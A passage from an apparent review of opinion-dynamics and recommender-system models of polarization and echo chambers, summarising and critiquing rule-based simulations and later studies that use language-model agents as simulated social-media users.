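When both islands are close to 0.5, averaging alone leaves a fraction (h − 1)/(h + 1) of the gap between them after each round, and biased assimilation adds back a fraction b. These fractions add like the gains of two loops, and the gap grows if their sum exceeds 1. The lower threshold for b is therefore 2/(h + 1).

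With b = 0.5, the same people can end in agreement or in near-total opposition, depending on their ties:

| Ties within own island | h | Threshold 2/(h + 1) | Final opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.40 | 0.87 and 0.13 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.20 | 0.98 and 0.02 |

Islands that start at 0.95 and 0.05 would move closer together in the middle row and further apart in the bottom one, so disagreement can last without growing. People with a bias of 1 or more need hardly any homophily to polarize. Bias and homophily depend on each other only at intermediate levels of bias.

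The result shows how a division develops but explains little about how it begins, since the islands disagree from the outset and nobody changes their ties. Dandekar and colleagues conclude that homophily is not enough to polarize a society without biased assimilation. They have shown this for people who, without that bias, would average their neighbours' opinions, but the conclusion fails in a later model with a different rule for persuasion.

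### Three simple recommenders

In the same paper, Dandekar and colleagues study readers who own red and blue books, which stand for two sides of an issue. The share of red books on a reader's shelf represents her opinion. An unbiased reader accepts recommendations of either colour with the same probability, while a biased reader accepts a recommended book with a probability equal to the share of her books that are that colour. A recommender is polarizing if, when most of a reader's books are one colour, the probability that the next book she accepts is that colour is higher than the colour's current share of her shelf.

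All three recommenders use only data on who owns which books. SimpleSALSA picks one of the reader's books at random, then a random owner of that book, and recommends a random book from that owner's collection. SimplePPR repeats the same walk many times and recommends the book it reaches most often. SimpleICF picks one of the reader's books at random and recommends the book most similar to it, as measured by shared owners.

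Suppose 60% of the resident's books are red and readers' shares of red books are spread evenly from 0 to 1. SimpleICF then recommends red 60% of the time. SimpleSALSA does so 53% of the time, since its walk passes through readers with other tastes. If she is unbiased, neither pushes her further towards red. If she is biased, red books make up 69% of those she accepts from SimpleICF and 63% of those she accepts from SimpleSALSA. SimplePPR always recommends red, because it picks the book that is easiest to reach from her shelf, and red books are slightly easier to reach. It therefore polarizes her even if she is unbiased.

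The proofs hold in the limit of very many books and readers and cover only the next accepted book, so they don't show where a reader ends up. But they do trace the problem to how a recommender uses its records. All three recommenders use the same records, and the one that always recommends the leading option, however narrow its lead, causes the problem even when the reader is unbiased.

### Opinions too far away to matter

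Bounded confidence is a simpler way to represent confirmation bias. People move towards opinions within a certain distance of their own and ignore the rest. In the basic model, a person with opinion x who meets someone with opinion y moves to x + μ(y − x) if the two opinions differ by less than a tolerance ε, and otherwise keeps her opinion. The parameter μ sets how far she moves.

Unlike the rule of Dandekar and colleagues, bounded confidence never makes anyone more extreme than the people they listen to, but it can split a population into clusters that no longer influence one another. The review *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) accordingly discusses bounded confidence under fragmentation and biased assimilation under polarization. Many of the papers below call both outcomes polarization.

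How disagreement is measured also matters once ties can change. Dandekar and colleagues add up differences of opinion only across ties, so their total would drop to zero if supporters and opponents of the high street scheme cut all contact. They acknowledge that it can be small in a network of two opposing factions with few ties between them. The measure suits a fixed network, but in the models that follow it would make the formation of echo chambers look like growing agreement.

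### Dropping people who disagree

*Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions* (Holme and Newman, 2006) presents an early and very simple model of changing ties. Opinions are labels with no distance between them, such as religions. At each step the model picks a random person. With probability φ she moves one of her ties to someone who shares her opinion, and otherwise she adopts the opinion of a random neighbour.

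Rewiring and imitation both tend to remove ties between people who disagree, so the network always ends up in separate communities that each hold one opinion. The balance between the two determines the size of those communities. If people only rewire, each original opinion keeps its own small community, whereas if they only imitate, most people end up in one giant community with a single opinion. In networks where people have four ties on average and ten people initially hold each opinion, the transition between these outcomes occurs when φ, the probability of rewiring instead of imitating, is about 0.46. Near that point, a slight increase in φ can produce many small communities instead of one dominant opinion.

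*Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* (Sasahara, Chen and colleagues, 2019) models a social media network that starts with 100 users, 400 randomly placed follows and random opinions between −1 and 1. When a user's turn comes, she sees the ten latest posts from the accounts she follows. She averages the posts that are within 0.4 of her own opinion, which is her tolerance, and moves a fraction μ of the way towards that average. For example, if a user at 0.2 sees posts at 0.4, 0.5 and −0.6, she ignores the last one. The other two average 0.45, so with μ = 0.5 she moves halfway there, to 0.325. She then reposts something within her tolerance or writes a post of her own. With probability q, she also unfollows someone who posted or reposted something outside her tolerance and follows somebody else instead.

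If users influence one another but never unfollow anyone, opinions may form clusters after a long time, but the network doesn't change. If users unfollow others but aren't influenced by them, opinions stay fixed and like-minded users slowly gather, though complete segregation may take very long. With both mechanisms, Sasahara and colleagues found that echo chambers form about ten times faster than when either is weak. Here the two mechanisms speed each other up because, as opinions converge within a group, outsiders become easier to identify and unfollow, and once they have gone, the group converges further.

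How users chose whom to follow next mattered less. Sasahara and colleagues had them follow random users, users whose posts had been reposted, or recommended users who had recently posted something they agreed with. The final number and diversity of opinion clusters were similar in all three cases, but the clusters formed more than twice as fast with recommendations. Following the original posters of reposts doubled the number of closed triangles, in which a user follows two accounts and one of those follows the other. Users in such triangles can receive the same opinion from several sources.

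However, the model's rules nearly guarantee the outcome. Users drop accounts only for posting disagreeable things, so the network can settle only when nobody sees anything disagreeable. Real networks do not look like that. When Sasahara and colleagues compared their model with political retweets on Twitter before the 2010 US elections, they had to stop the simulation when its segregation matched the data. At that point, its share of closed triangles was also about right, and the differences of opinion between pairs of users had a similar two-peaked distribution. This is modest support for the model, since they had also tuned the influence and tolerance parameters. With a large enough tolerance, the model produces a single group.

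### Recommending new ties

In Sasahara and colleagues' model, users bring about a division themselves, and link recommendation speeds it up. In *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) ask whether link recommendation could cause a division without users contributing to it. Their recommender ignores opinions and favours people who already have many neighbours in common, resembling the "people you may know" suggestions on real platforms.

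Santos and colleagues find that ties between people with many shared neighbours produce tight-knit groups, in which opinions can develop separately. They call these groups inadvertent echo chambers because nobody in the model is trying to avoid disagreement. They also found that recommending people with few shared neighbours moderated opinions in simulated populations where some people shift their opinions towards those of outsiders they meet and others shift away.

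Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, show that a recommender's effect depends heavily on the initial network. They generated networks of 400 users and about 5,500 follows, varying initial homophily (how likely a user is to hold the typical opinion of her community) and modularity (how much users follow others within their own community). For each combination, they generated 500 networks and ran each one once with a recommender and once without. Whenever a user accepted a recommendation, she unfollowed another account at random.

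They tested three recommenders that use only the network and one that matches people by opinion. They also used two very different rules for how opinions change. One was bounded confidence, and in the other, users learn about a factual question, such as whether a new drug works, by running trials and sharing the results. They measured echo chambers by the correlation between each user's opinion and the average opinion of the accounts she follows.

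Under both rules, every recommender strengthened echo chambers when more than half of users held their community's opinion and the communities still had many ties between them. When opinions had little to do with community, the recommenders that use only the network had little effect or a slightly negative one. When the communities were already well separated, the effect was usually negligible, and two of the recommenders could even reduce echo chambers by mixing distant communities. In these simulations, recommenders strengthen echo chambers most when communities are only partly divided, so switching one off after the division is complete would reveal little about its effect.

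The direction of the effect is more alarming than its size. For one widely used method, personalised PageRank, the correlation in the most favourable of four extreme starting networks rose by 0.08 under bounded confidence and by 0.02 in the fact-finding version. When users dropped the accounts they disagreed with most, instead of random ones, the increases were 0.76 and 0.42. As in Sasahara and colleagues' model, which accounts people drop matters far more than which ones the platform suggests. The comparison may even overstate the effect of recommenders, because nobody changes ties in the runs without one, so the measured effect includes that of ordinary turnover.

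Cinus and colleagues also measured how rarely a random walk through the network crosses from one side to the other. By this measure, the method that compares only immediate neighbours slightly reduced polarization in most networks, while the two that look beyond them generally increased it. A platform could therefore weaken or strengthen the division by choosing among recommenders that all appear neutral about opinions.

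### Friends of friends

Two papers from 2026 model recommendations based on mutual friends in more detail. In *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026) use the same rewiring and imitation as Holme and Newman, but with two opinions, each held by half of the population at the start. In their main simulations, 100 people have an average of four ties each. When someone rewires, she moves a tie to a person who shares her opinion. In the "global" version, that person can be anyone in the network, and in the "local" version, only a friend of a friend.

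Frequent global rewiring splits the network into two communities of almost equal size, while local rewiring breaks it into many small ones and leaves some people with no ties. In networks that begin with tight local clusters, echo chambers most often contain about 8% of the population, compared with about 18% and 37% in the two less clustered types. Local rewiring also keeps the two opinions more evenly balanced, which Veider and colleagues count as greater polarization.

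The fragmentation results from limits on who can find whom. Each time someone moves a tie, the person they drop loses one. In the global version, any like-minded stranger may later form a tie with that person. In the local version, only friends of friends can form new ties, so someone who has lost all their ties can't gain another, and two groups that have lost their last connection can never restore it. Veider and colleagues treat global rewiring as a user's free choice and local rewiring as the work of an algorithm. But mutual friends also limited people's choices in the university that Kossinets and Watts studied, so the local version may describe ordinary social life just as well.

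Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, extend the model of Santos and colleagues with a recommender that uses both mutual friends and shared opinions. The probability of recommending a given stranger is

ρ × opinion similarity + (1 − ρ) × structural similarity,

so that ρ = 0 uses only mutual friends and ρ = 1 only opinions. Two exponents, β for opinion and η for structure, set how strongly the recommender favours the most similar candidates. Users accept every recommendation and drop a random tie in exchange. They then update their opinions by

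new opinion = 0.99 × old opinion + 0.1 × average of tanh(0.3 × neighbour's opinion).

The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, which caps the influence of extremists and keeps opinions between −10 and 10. Under this rule, people on the same side push one another towards more extreme opinions. In a connected network with fixed or randomly changing ties, everybody ends up on one side, at about 9.95 or −9.95. If a recommender separates supporters from opponents, each group moves to its own extreme. The recommender determines whether one or two camps form, but the opinion rule makes them extreme.

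When Dantas Franco and colleagues set the two exponents equal and raised them together, polarization eventually appeared at every value of ρ. With mostly opinion-based recommendations, it appeared at exponents close to 1, and the network split into two groups of similar size. With mostly structural recommendations, which are based on mutual friends, polarization appeared only at higher exponents, and the network split into a large majority surrounded by many small opposing communities. This fragmentation agrees with the splintering that Veider and colleagues found.

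The most hopeful result came from a recommender that responded strongly to opinions but only weakly to mutual friends. With ρ between about 0.5 and 0.75 and η below 0.4, the network stayed connected, both opinions survived, and the average distance from neutral was lowest. Dantas Franco and colleagues conclude that a little structural similarity can counteract homophily. But as η approaches 0, the structural term in their formula recommends all strangers equally, so some of the benefit may come from nearly random introductions rather than from mutual friends.

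### Where the update rule decides the result

Some findings hold across models with different rules. Ties within tight clusters help disagreement last. They slow averaging in Golub and Jackson's networks and produce more echo chambers in Veider and colleagues' networks. Likewise, in the simulations in *Opinion dynamics with backfire effect and biased assimilation* (2021), networks with more random ties were harder to polarize. In models where people can drop ties over disagreement, doing so has a larger effect than how they find new ones.

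The role of homophily is less settled. In *Differentiation without Distancing* (Mäs and Flache, 2013), people exchange arguments instead of averaging their opinions. When two supporters of the high street scheme talk, one concerned about accidents and the other about air quality, each gains a new reason and both end up more convinced than either was before, which averaging could not produce. In this model a population can split into opposing camps without any hostility between them, but only if people prefer to talk to those who are similar. The split therefore depends on homophily, which Dandekar and colleagues found insufficient without biased assimilation.

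A recommender's effect on polarization can also reverse. *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* (2026) cites work by Mäs and Bischofberger in which whether personalisation polarizes depended largely on the opinion model. The recommender's design can reverse the effect even when the opinion model stays the same. In *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization*, Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet (2021) applied several recommenders to real Twitter networks, with users who average their neighbours' opinions, and found that some increased polarization and others reduced it. Their measure of polarization takes account of the network as well as the opinions, which may explain how it can rise even though averaging brings opinions closer together.

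The rules differ most on the effect of contact with the other side. Under averaging, contact always helps in the end. Under bounded confidence, it does nothing if the other side is too far away. Under biased assimilation with b above 1, even a balanced set of neighbours makes a committed person more extreme. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* (2025) models people who react against the opposing party's choices. In one of its cases, everyone reaches agreement if they see a representative sample of the population, but showing them the other party's choices more often can polarize them. Cinus and colleagues found that replacing even a small share of recommendations with users of differing opinion reversed the growth of echo chambers, but they tested this only on users who ignore distant views or learn from evidence, not on users who react against distant views.

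## Models that combine all three mechanisms

Each of the models so far leaves out part of the feedback loop. In *The Triple-Filter Bubble*, Geschke, Lorenz and Holtz (2019) tried to include all of it in one simulation, where information passes through an individual filter (a person's own bias), a social filter (their friends) and a technological filter (a recommender).

People and pieces of information have positions on a map with two axes, which could stand for views on cars and on council spending. A person remembers a limited number of pieces, and her attitude is their average position. She will probably accept a new piece close to her attitude and reject a distant one, which is a softer version of bounded confidence. Once her memory is full, each piece she accepts replaces an old one. If she remembers twenty pieces and replaces one at 0.1 on one axis with one at 0.5, her attitude on that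 axis moves by 0.4/20, or 0.02.

Geschke and colleagues compared twelve scenarios. In the social filter, friends pass on pieces of information they remember, and in some scenarios people also replace friends. The recommender picks pieces close to each person's attitude. The scenarios also differ in whether new information reaches everyone at once or each person separately.

The individual filter was enough to produce separate groups if new information reached a large part of the population, as broadcast news does, because people who started with similar views then accepted and remembered the same pieces. Adding friends and a recommender made the groups more distinct and less connected. Without the social filter, however, a group is just a set of people who remember the same things, whether or not they know one another, and such groups could form even in a 1970s television audience.

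The recommender in this model is crude, because it has direct access to everyone's attitudes instead of inferring them from clicks. *The Bubble Machine*, a later rebuild, includes a real collaborative filter, which bases recommendations on the choices of similar users and gave similar results. Slightly changing the recommender to show items within the range a user would accept could make what people saw more diverse.

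*The roots of polarization in the individual reward system* also reports that confirmation bias alone can create and maintain substantial polarization, and that one-sided exposure makes polarization faster and stronger. But the model represents both like-minded friends and personalised feeds as a higher chance of seeing information that people already agree with, so it can't separate their effects.

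### An algorithm that picks like-minded partners

Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, reduced the problem to two numbers. In their main simulations, 500 people with opinions between 0 and 1 meet in pairs and follow the basic bounded-confidence rule, moving to the midpoint if their opinions are within the tolerance ε. An algorithm chooses the partners, and the probability that it picks a given partner is proportional to

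(distance between the two opinions)^−γ.

At γ = 0, the resident is equally likely to meet any partner. Suppose she is at 0.8 and could meet someone at 0.7 or someone at 0.5. The second person is three times as far from her as the first, so she is three times as likely to meet the first when γ = 1 and almost six times as likely when γ = 1.6.

With a tolerance of 0.32, the population reaches agreement when there is no algorithmic bias, but usually splits into two camps of similar size when the strength of that bias, γ, is 1.6. With a tolerance of 0.35, extra camps begin to appear once γ reaches 1.3. With a tolerance of 0.2, people form two camps even without algorithmic bias, and adding it moves the number towards three. Above a tolerance of 0.4, the population always reaches agreement.

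But agreement may take so long that it makes no practical difference. At a tolerance of 0.4, the time to a stable outcome grows roughly as exp(γ^3.4), so it is nearly three times as long with γ = 1 as with no algorithmic bias, and about fifty times as long with γ = 1.5. Each meeting reduces the population's total disagreement in proportion to the distance between the partners' opinions, and the algorithm keeps pairing people who already nearly agree. The slowdown occurs even at a tolerance of 1, when everybody listens to everybody.

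In an earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization* (2018), Sîrbu and colleagues modelled an already divided population by leaving a gap around 0.5 in the starting opinions. The gap raised the tolerance people needed to reach agreement, and algorithmic bias raised it further. With a strong enough bias, only people willing to listen to almost anyone could still agree. Small populations also split more easily than large ones, perhaps because fewer people hold the opinions in between. Both results matter for online communities, which are often small and form around existing disagreements.

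Sîrbu and colleagues interpret γ as the effect of an algorithm. But the same formula would describe people who prefer similar company, since the model has no network of ties and anyone can meet anyone. It therefore shows what happens when biased people mostly meet others like themselves, whether an algorithm or their own preference brings them together.

Adding a network can change the result. *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments* applies an extended version of the model to Italian Twitter users who argued about players taking the knee during the Euro 2020 football tournament. In simulations that started from the users' recorded ties and opinions, algorithmic bias made the discussion less polarized. The extended model also gives people different tolerances and adds mass media, so the network may not be the only reason for the reversal.

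An algorithm could also favour contact between people who differ. *Positive algorithmic bias cannot stop fragmentation in homophilic networks* (2020) tests this with a version of Schelling's segregation model, in which people move away from neighbours who are unlike them. In this model, the extra contact does not prevent the network from fragmenting, whereas Cinus and colleagues found that a small share of recommendations favouring such contact reversed the growth of echo chambers. One possible reason for the difference is that a recommender can accomplish little if people soon drop their ties to those who disagree with them.

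### Recommendations that draw on friends' tastes

*When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (Tang, Huang and Sang, 2025) models a recommender that uses both people's reactions and their friends' interests. It recommends products. Each user has a list of numbers, one for her interest in each product category, so her match with a camera is her number for cameras. Four settings control the model's behavior.

The personalisation setting, a, determines how strongly the recommender favours good matches. An item's chance of selection is proportional to e^(a × match), so with the default a = 5, an item with a match of 0.5 is about twelve times as likely to appear as one with a match of 0. With a = 0, every item is equally likely to appear. The second setting is the weight on the user's own interests. The rest goes to the average interests of her neighbours in the network, and by default the two weights are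 equal.

The other two settings concern the user. She reacts positively to an item with match m with probability

(1 + m)ᵇ / ((1 + m)ᵇ + (1 − m)ᵇ) + leniency/2,

where b is the strength of her confirmation bias and leniency is a general tendency to approve of things. With no leniency and b = 1, this is the click rule of Rossi and colleagues, and a user with a match of 0.2 approves 60% of the time. With the default b = 5, she approves 88% of the time. After each list of twenty items, her interests shift towards the items she liked and away from those she disliked.

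The model uses the same numbers for a user's tastes and for the recommender's record of them, so the record is always accurate. Neighbours affect a user only through what the recommender shows her. The network is fixed, and nobody follows or unfollows anyone. The model therefore covers the effects of existing similarity between neighbours but not how similar people form new ties.

Tang and colleagues ran the model on data from two consumer review sites, Ciao (7,375 users) and Epinions (22,164 users), whose members can mark other members as trusted. Past ratings set the users' starting interests, and the model generated all their later behaviour. On Ciao, the recommended items came from a narrowing range of categories at every level of personalisation they tried. Stronger confirmation bias and greater leniency each narrowed the range further, made neighbours more alike and increased clustering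 in the whole population. Stronger personalisation also narrowed the range, but clustering rose and then fell as personalisation increased, possibly because very personal recommendations moved users' interests in many different directions.

Giving more weight to neighbours made each user's recommendations more varied, but it also made neighbours more alike and the population more clustered. Tang and colleagues conclude that using more social information helps to alleviate echo chambers and homogenization. The more varied recommendations support this conclusion, but the greater similarity between neighbours contradicts it.

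They also tested four remedies. The table shows how each changed the variety and accuracy of recommendations, averaged over 1,000 rounds.

| Remedy | Variety, Ciao | Accuracy, Ciao | Variety, Epinions | Accuracy, Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalise less for users with narrow interests | +6.6% | −2.4% | +6.7% | −3.7% |
| Give negative reactions more weight | +5.7% | −2.1% | +6.4% | −2.7% |
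| Reorder each list for variety | +15.5% | −0.6% | +7.4% | +3.3% |
| Give neighbours with extreme tastes less weight | +5.5% | −7.9% | +11.8% | −4.9% |

Reordering lists increased variety with the smallest loss of accuracy, but it did little to reduce clustering. Giving less weight to neighbours with extreme tastes reduced clustering by 10% on Ciao and 13% on Epinions, but it also reduced accuracy the most.

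That loss of accuracy is partly due to how accuracy is measured. Tang and colleagues scale each user's interest scores so that their squares add up to 1, then count a recommendation as accurate if its match with the user exceeds 0.7. Someone equally interested in three categories has a match of only 0.58 with an item from any one of them. Since most items belong to one category, almost nothing the recommender could show her would count as accurate. A remedy that broadens people's interests will therefore tend to lower measured accuracy, even if they like what they see.

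### Is the narrowing inevitable?

Tang and colleagues write that their theory proves echo chambers and homogenization "will inevitably occur". They use "echo chamber" to mean that a user's recommendations cover fewer categories. This is closer to a filter bubble and requires neither a like-minded group nor shared opinions.

The proofs are also narrower than the model. They set leniency to zero and give neighbours no weight, so they leave out the social network. They then replace the formulas above with straight-line approximations, which reduces the model to

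new interest in a category = (1 + λ × number of items in the category) × old interest,

where λ depends on the strength of confirmation bias, the speed of updating and the total number of items. Personalisation has dropped out too. In this equation, a user's interests grow at exactly the same rate whether the recommender knows her tastes or picks items at random. What remains is a biased user reacting to a catalogue.

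To prove that users become more alike, Tang and colleagues multiply two users' interest scores for each category and add up the results. This total can rise just because the scores get bigger. If every category has the same number of items, all interests grow by the same percentage, so each user's balance between them stays the same. The total still rises for any two users who start with some similarity, even though they have become no more alike.

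The proof also applies only to pairs of users who are both already interested almost entirely in the same category. With ten categories of equal size, the product of their two numbers for that category must be at least 99.4% of its maximum.

The second proof, that recommendations become less varied, can fail when categories differ in size. Suppose a site has 80 articles on football and 20 on gardening, and a reader has an interest of 0.1 in football and 0.995 in gardening. With a = 1, gardening makes up about 38% of her recommendations. As her interests grow, this share rises towards half, so her feed becomes more varied before it narrows.

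The simulations are better evidence than the proofs because they use the full formulas, include neighbours and measure similarity on a common scale. They show that recommendations narrow under the settings Tang and colleagues tried, but not that this must happen or that people end up sharing opinions.

### Which comes first, segregation or polarization?

Unlike the model of Tang and colleagues, the model of Zhao and colleagues lets users change their ties. It has 500 users with opinions between −1 and 1, each following 15 others. Users influence and unfollow one another much as in the model of Sasahara and colleagues, here with a tolerance of 0.45. They also see up to ten recommended posts at every step. When they unfollow an account, they replace it with the author of a recommended post they agree with, so content recommendation can create new ties.

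Whether opinions or the network divides into camps first depends mainly on how fast opinions change compared with ties. In one example with randomly chosen recommendations, opinions divided first when users moved 5% of the way towards posts they agreed with at each step. When they moved only 0.5% of the way, with the same probability of changing ties, the network divided first.

Zhao and colleagues then compared two recommenders across 1,024 combinations of settings, with 36 runs of each. The opinion-based recommender shows posts closest to the user's view, and the structure-based one shows recent posts by people who share many neighbours with the user. When influence and changes in ties were about equally strong, the opinion-based recommender made segregation more likely to come first. In some cases where influence dominated, it made this less likely.

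Recommending by opinion often reduced temporary polarization in communities that eventually reached agreement. But it made tight groups more common in communities that segregated first. These communities ended with 123% more closed triangles than those that polarized first, compared with 17% more under the structure-based recommender.

Reposting had a larger effect on the outcome. Communities that segregated first almost always ended in agreement when users could not repost. When they could, a substantial share ended in separate camps, and users in these communities changed their ties 34% more often. One reason is that a repost carries its original author's opinion. Suppose the resident is at 0.6 and follows a neighbour at 0.3, who reposts something at −0.1. The post is close enough to the neighbour's opinion for him to agree with it, but too far from the resident's for her to agree. She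 may unfollow him over it, although their own opinions are close.

Reposting can also bring people together, because it carries opinions beyond an author's followers. In one example with random recommendations, two camps formed without reposting, but merged when users reposted 10% of the time. With reposting, the community took about nine times as long to settle.

Zhao and colleagues base their measure of segregation on the share of follows between users with similar opinions, so it also reaches its maximum when everyone agrees. A community that "segregates" before reaching agreement may therefore never have had separate groups. This makes it less surprising that communities often reach agreement without reposting.

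They suggest that platforms switch recommenders as a community develops, starting with opinion-based recommendations while discouraging reposts, and later using structure-based ones to loosen established groups. Their evidence comes from runs that each used one recommender throughout, so it doesn't show that switching would work.

### What each mechanism adds

Switching off confirmation bias has the clearest effect in the model of Sîrbu and colleagues, where everyone then listens to everyone and eventually agrees, however strongly the algorithm favours similar partners. The model of Tang and colleagues cannot isolate this effect, because setting the bias to zero makes users react at random, which also removes their tastes.

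Other models can produce echo chambers without any bias. In *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers*, Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch (2018) simulated agents who update their beliefs by the rules of probability, without error. Echo chambers still formed, and larger networks promoted them. Broadcasting true information to everyone weakened the effect without eliminating it, and worked better on agents who were new to the network. Since bias can also separate people without a social network, as in the triple-filter model, the presence of an echo chamber doesn't show whether bias or the network produced it.

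Switching off the recommender often changes less. The triple-filter model produces separate groups even without a recommender. Zhao and colleagues left random recommendations out of their main comparison but included them in a smaller test. There, the structure-based recommender produced 60% more closed triangles than random recommendations, while their other measures hardly differed. They also calculated how strongly posts would pull opinions in different directions in several idealised networks. The pull was nearly the same under all three recommenders and depended mostly on which opinions people already held.

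The recommender makes a decisive difference in a narrow range of conditions, where the combined effect of the mechanisms can exceed the sum of their separate effects. In the model of Sîrbu and colleagues, neither a tolerance of 0.32 alone nor an algorithmic bias of 1.6 when everyone listens to everyone divides the population, but together they usually produce two camps. With a tolerance above 0.4, the algorithm only delays agreement, and with a tolerance of 0.2, people are already divided without the algorithm. Mechanisms can also speed one another up, as influence and unfollowing did in the model of Sasahara and colleagues.

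This is evidence for reinforcement between pairs of mechanisms. To measure what combining all three adds, researchers would need to run the same model with every combination of them on and off, and to represent homophily and the recommender separately instead of with the single number γ.

Several assumptions make division more likely in these models. In Zhao and colleagues' model, users who drop an account they disagree with can replace it only with one they agree with. Sîrbu and colleagues give people a fixed tolerance. Neither model includes outside events or the lasting pull of a person's original views, both of which limited the feed's effect in Rossi and colleagues' model.

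Most of the recommenders in these models also have exact data on users' opinions or tastes. A real recommender has to infer them from behaviour, so it would probably sort people by opinion less precisely than the simulated ones do.

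## Simulations with language-model agents

The results of rule-based models often depend on the formula for how what people read changes their opinions. Some researchers now replace that formula with a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, and have it play the part of every user. They call these simulated users agents.

### From a formula to a prompt

Suppose the resident who wants to close her high street to cars were an agent. On her turn, the simulator would assemble a prompt that includes a persona, which might describe her as a 41-year-old teacher who cycles to work and supports the closure. The prompt would also include a feed of a few posts and a memory of what she had recently read and done, and it would end with the actions open to her, such as posting, reposting, following someone or doing nothing. The language model would reply with an action, the wording of a post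 or a new opinion. The simulator would then carry out the action and build the next agent's prompt.

Ordinary code still sets the order in which users act and selects the posts in each feed with a formula. The language model generates only the users' reactions.

One advantage of language-model agents is that they can respond to how a post is worded. In *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) had agents who disliked remote work read a post supporting it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the post moved the agents' opinions an average of 0.23 towards its author's. When the researchers added a sentence dismissing anyone who disagreed, the shift fell to 0.06. Most rule-based models would treat the two posts as identical because both express the same position.

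The disadvantage is that researchers have to discover which rule the language model follows. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tested three models across the whole range of opinions. Agents were most likely to change their minds when the opinion of a post's author was 0.4 to 0.6 away from their own. When agent and author held opposite extremes, the probability fell to between 8% and 24%, which resembles a soft version of bounded confidence. But posts from the other side also pushed agents further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, and the simulator's code contains no rule for either behaviour.

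### A platform that does not predict taste

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, used such agents to study how few features a platform needs to produce echo chambers. They created 500 users with personas drawn from the American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters. The personas included age, income, education, religion and party, and a language model added details such as occupations and hobbies. In each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow another user. The main runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and two other language models produced the same broad patterns.

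Each feed had ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five from strangers. The strangers' posts were more likely to appear if other users had reposted them often. This is a simple popularity ranking, although Larooij and Törnberg describe the platform as free of recommendation algorithms. The ranking does not predict what a particular user will like.

The users nevertheless formed strongly partisan networks. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index, which is

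(ties across groups − ties within groups) / all ties.

It averaged −0.84 over five runs, so about 92% of follows stayed within a political group. Attention was also very unequal, with the top tenth of users holding 75% to 80% of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, though the correlation was only 0.11.

Larooij and Törnberg attribute these patterns to a loop between reposts and follows. For example, the resident might follow a fellow campaigner who reposts a councillor's argument for cycle lanes. She likes it and follows the councillor, through whose reposts she finds more people who agree with her. Because users mostly repost what suits their side, the new people found this way tend to be on that side too. This is a shortened version of the tie loop because it doesn't require anyone's opinion to change.

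They then tested six interventions, in stronger forms than a real platform would be likely to adopt.

| Intervention | Followers of the most-followed user | Effect on partisan ties | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | E–I index of −0.84 | – |
| Show strangers' posts newest first | 56 | No reduction | Partisan users gained influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | None measurable | Attention became somewhat more equal |
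| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | Little | Little |
| Favour empathetic, well-reasoned posts | 168 | E–I index of −0.74 | Partisan users lost influence |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | Little | Users followed and reposted more |
| Hide biographies when users decide whom to follow | 192 | Little | Little |

Favouring empathetic and well-reasoned posts raised the share of follows between groups from about 8% to 13%. Even this improvement is uncertain, because one of the five runs without intervention also had an index of −0.74. Favouring posts from the other party failed because users kept engaging mainly with their own side.

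The newest-first feed removed the popularity ranking and made attention much more equal, lowering the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51. Yet the network stayed just as partisan. In this simulation, echo chambers could form without predictions of taste or a ranking by popularity. This fits the rule-based model of Sasahara and colleagues, where the way users found new accounts affected the speed of separation more than its outcome. But the simulation doesn't show whether a recommender that learned users' tastes would add to the division, because no version included one. With 92% of follows already within groups, such a recommender could hardly have made the ties more partisan. It might matter more in a community that starts out less divided.

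The evidence for the repost–follow loop is weaker. An agent with a partisan persona might pick allies from any feed, and enough of these choices would divide the network without any feedback loop. Switching off reposting, as Zhao and colleagues did in their rule-based model, would have helped distinguish the two explanations, but none of the six interventions did this. Larooij and Törnberg also measured only ties and attention, so their simulation cannot show whether echo chambers changed anyone's opinions.

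### Recommended ties and recommended posts

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues let opinions change. In their main simulations, 100 agents discuss remote work on a network where each has about five ties. At each step, one agent writes a post, and a language model gives every recipient a new opinion based on the post and the recipient's current opinion and stubbornness. The agents don't remember earlier posts.

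The researchers compared link recommendation, which added ties, with content recommendation, which showed each post to four extra people. Both types of recommendation chose people either by shared neighbours or by a combination of closeness in the network and similarity of opinion. The researchers measured polarization as the variance of opinions, which reaches its maximum of 1 when half the agents are at each extreme, and extremity as the average distance from neutral.

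After 200 steps, polarization averaged 0.64 without recommendations and was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them. Extremity rose from 0.80 to between 0.90 and 0.92. Link and content recommendation had broadly similar effects.

However, the simulator added all the recommended ties before the first post, and every agent accepted them. Opinions could not affect the network after that, so this part of the experiment does not include the full feedback loop. Recommending content based partly on opinion does create a shorter loop, because the simulator updated its recommendations as opinions changed. It also produced the largest increase in polarization, 0.12, but that increase may come simply from matching agents by opinion rather than from updating the matches. Fixing the matches at the start would separate the two explanations.

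Recommendations also exposed agents to more posts. The 200 new ties, for example, were added to a network with only about 250. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues stopped each run once it reached the same number of exposures as without recommendations, the increase in polarization shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. So part of the effect came from the amount of contact rather than the choice of contacts. Very large numbers of recommendations sometimes produced less polarization than moderate numbers, perhaps because they connected more agents with different opinions.

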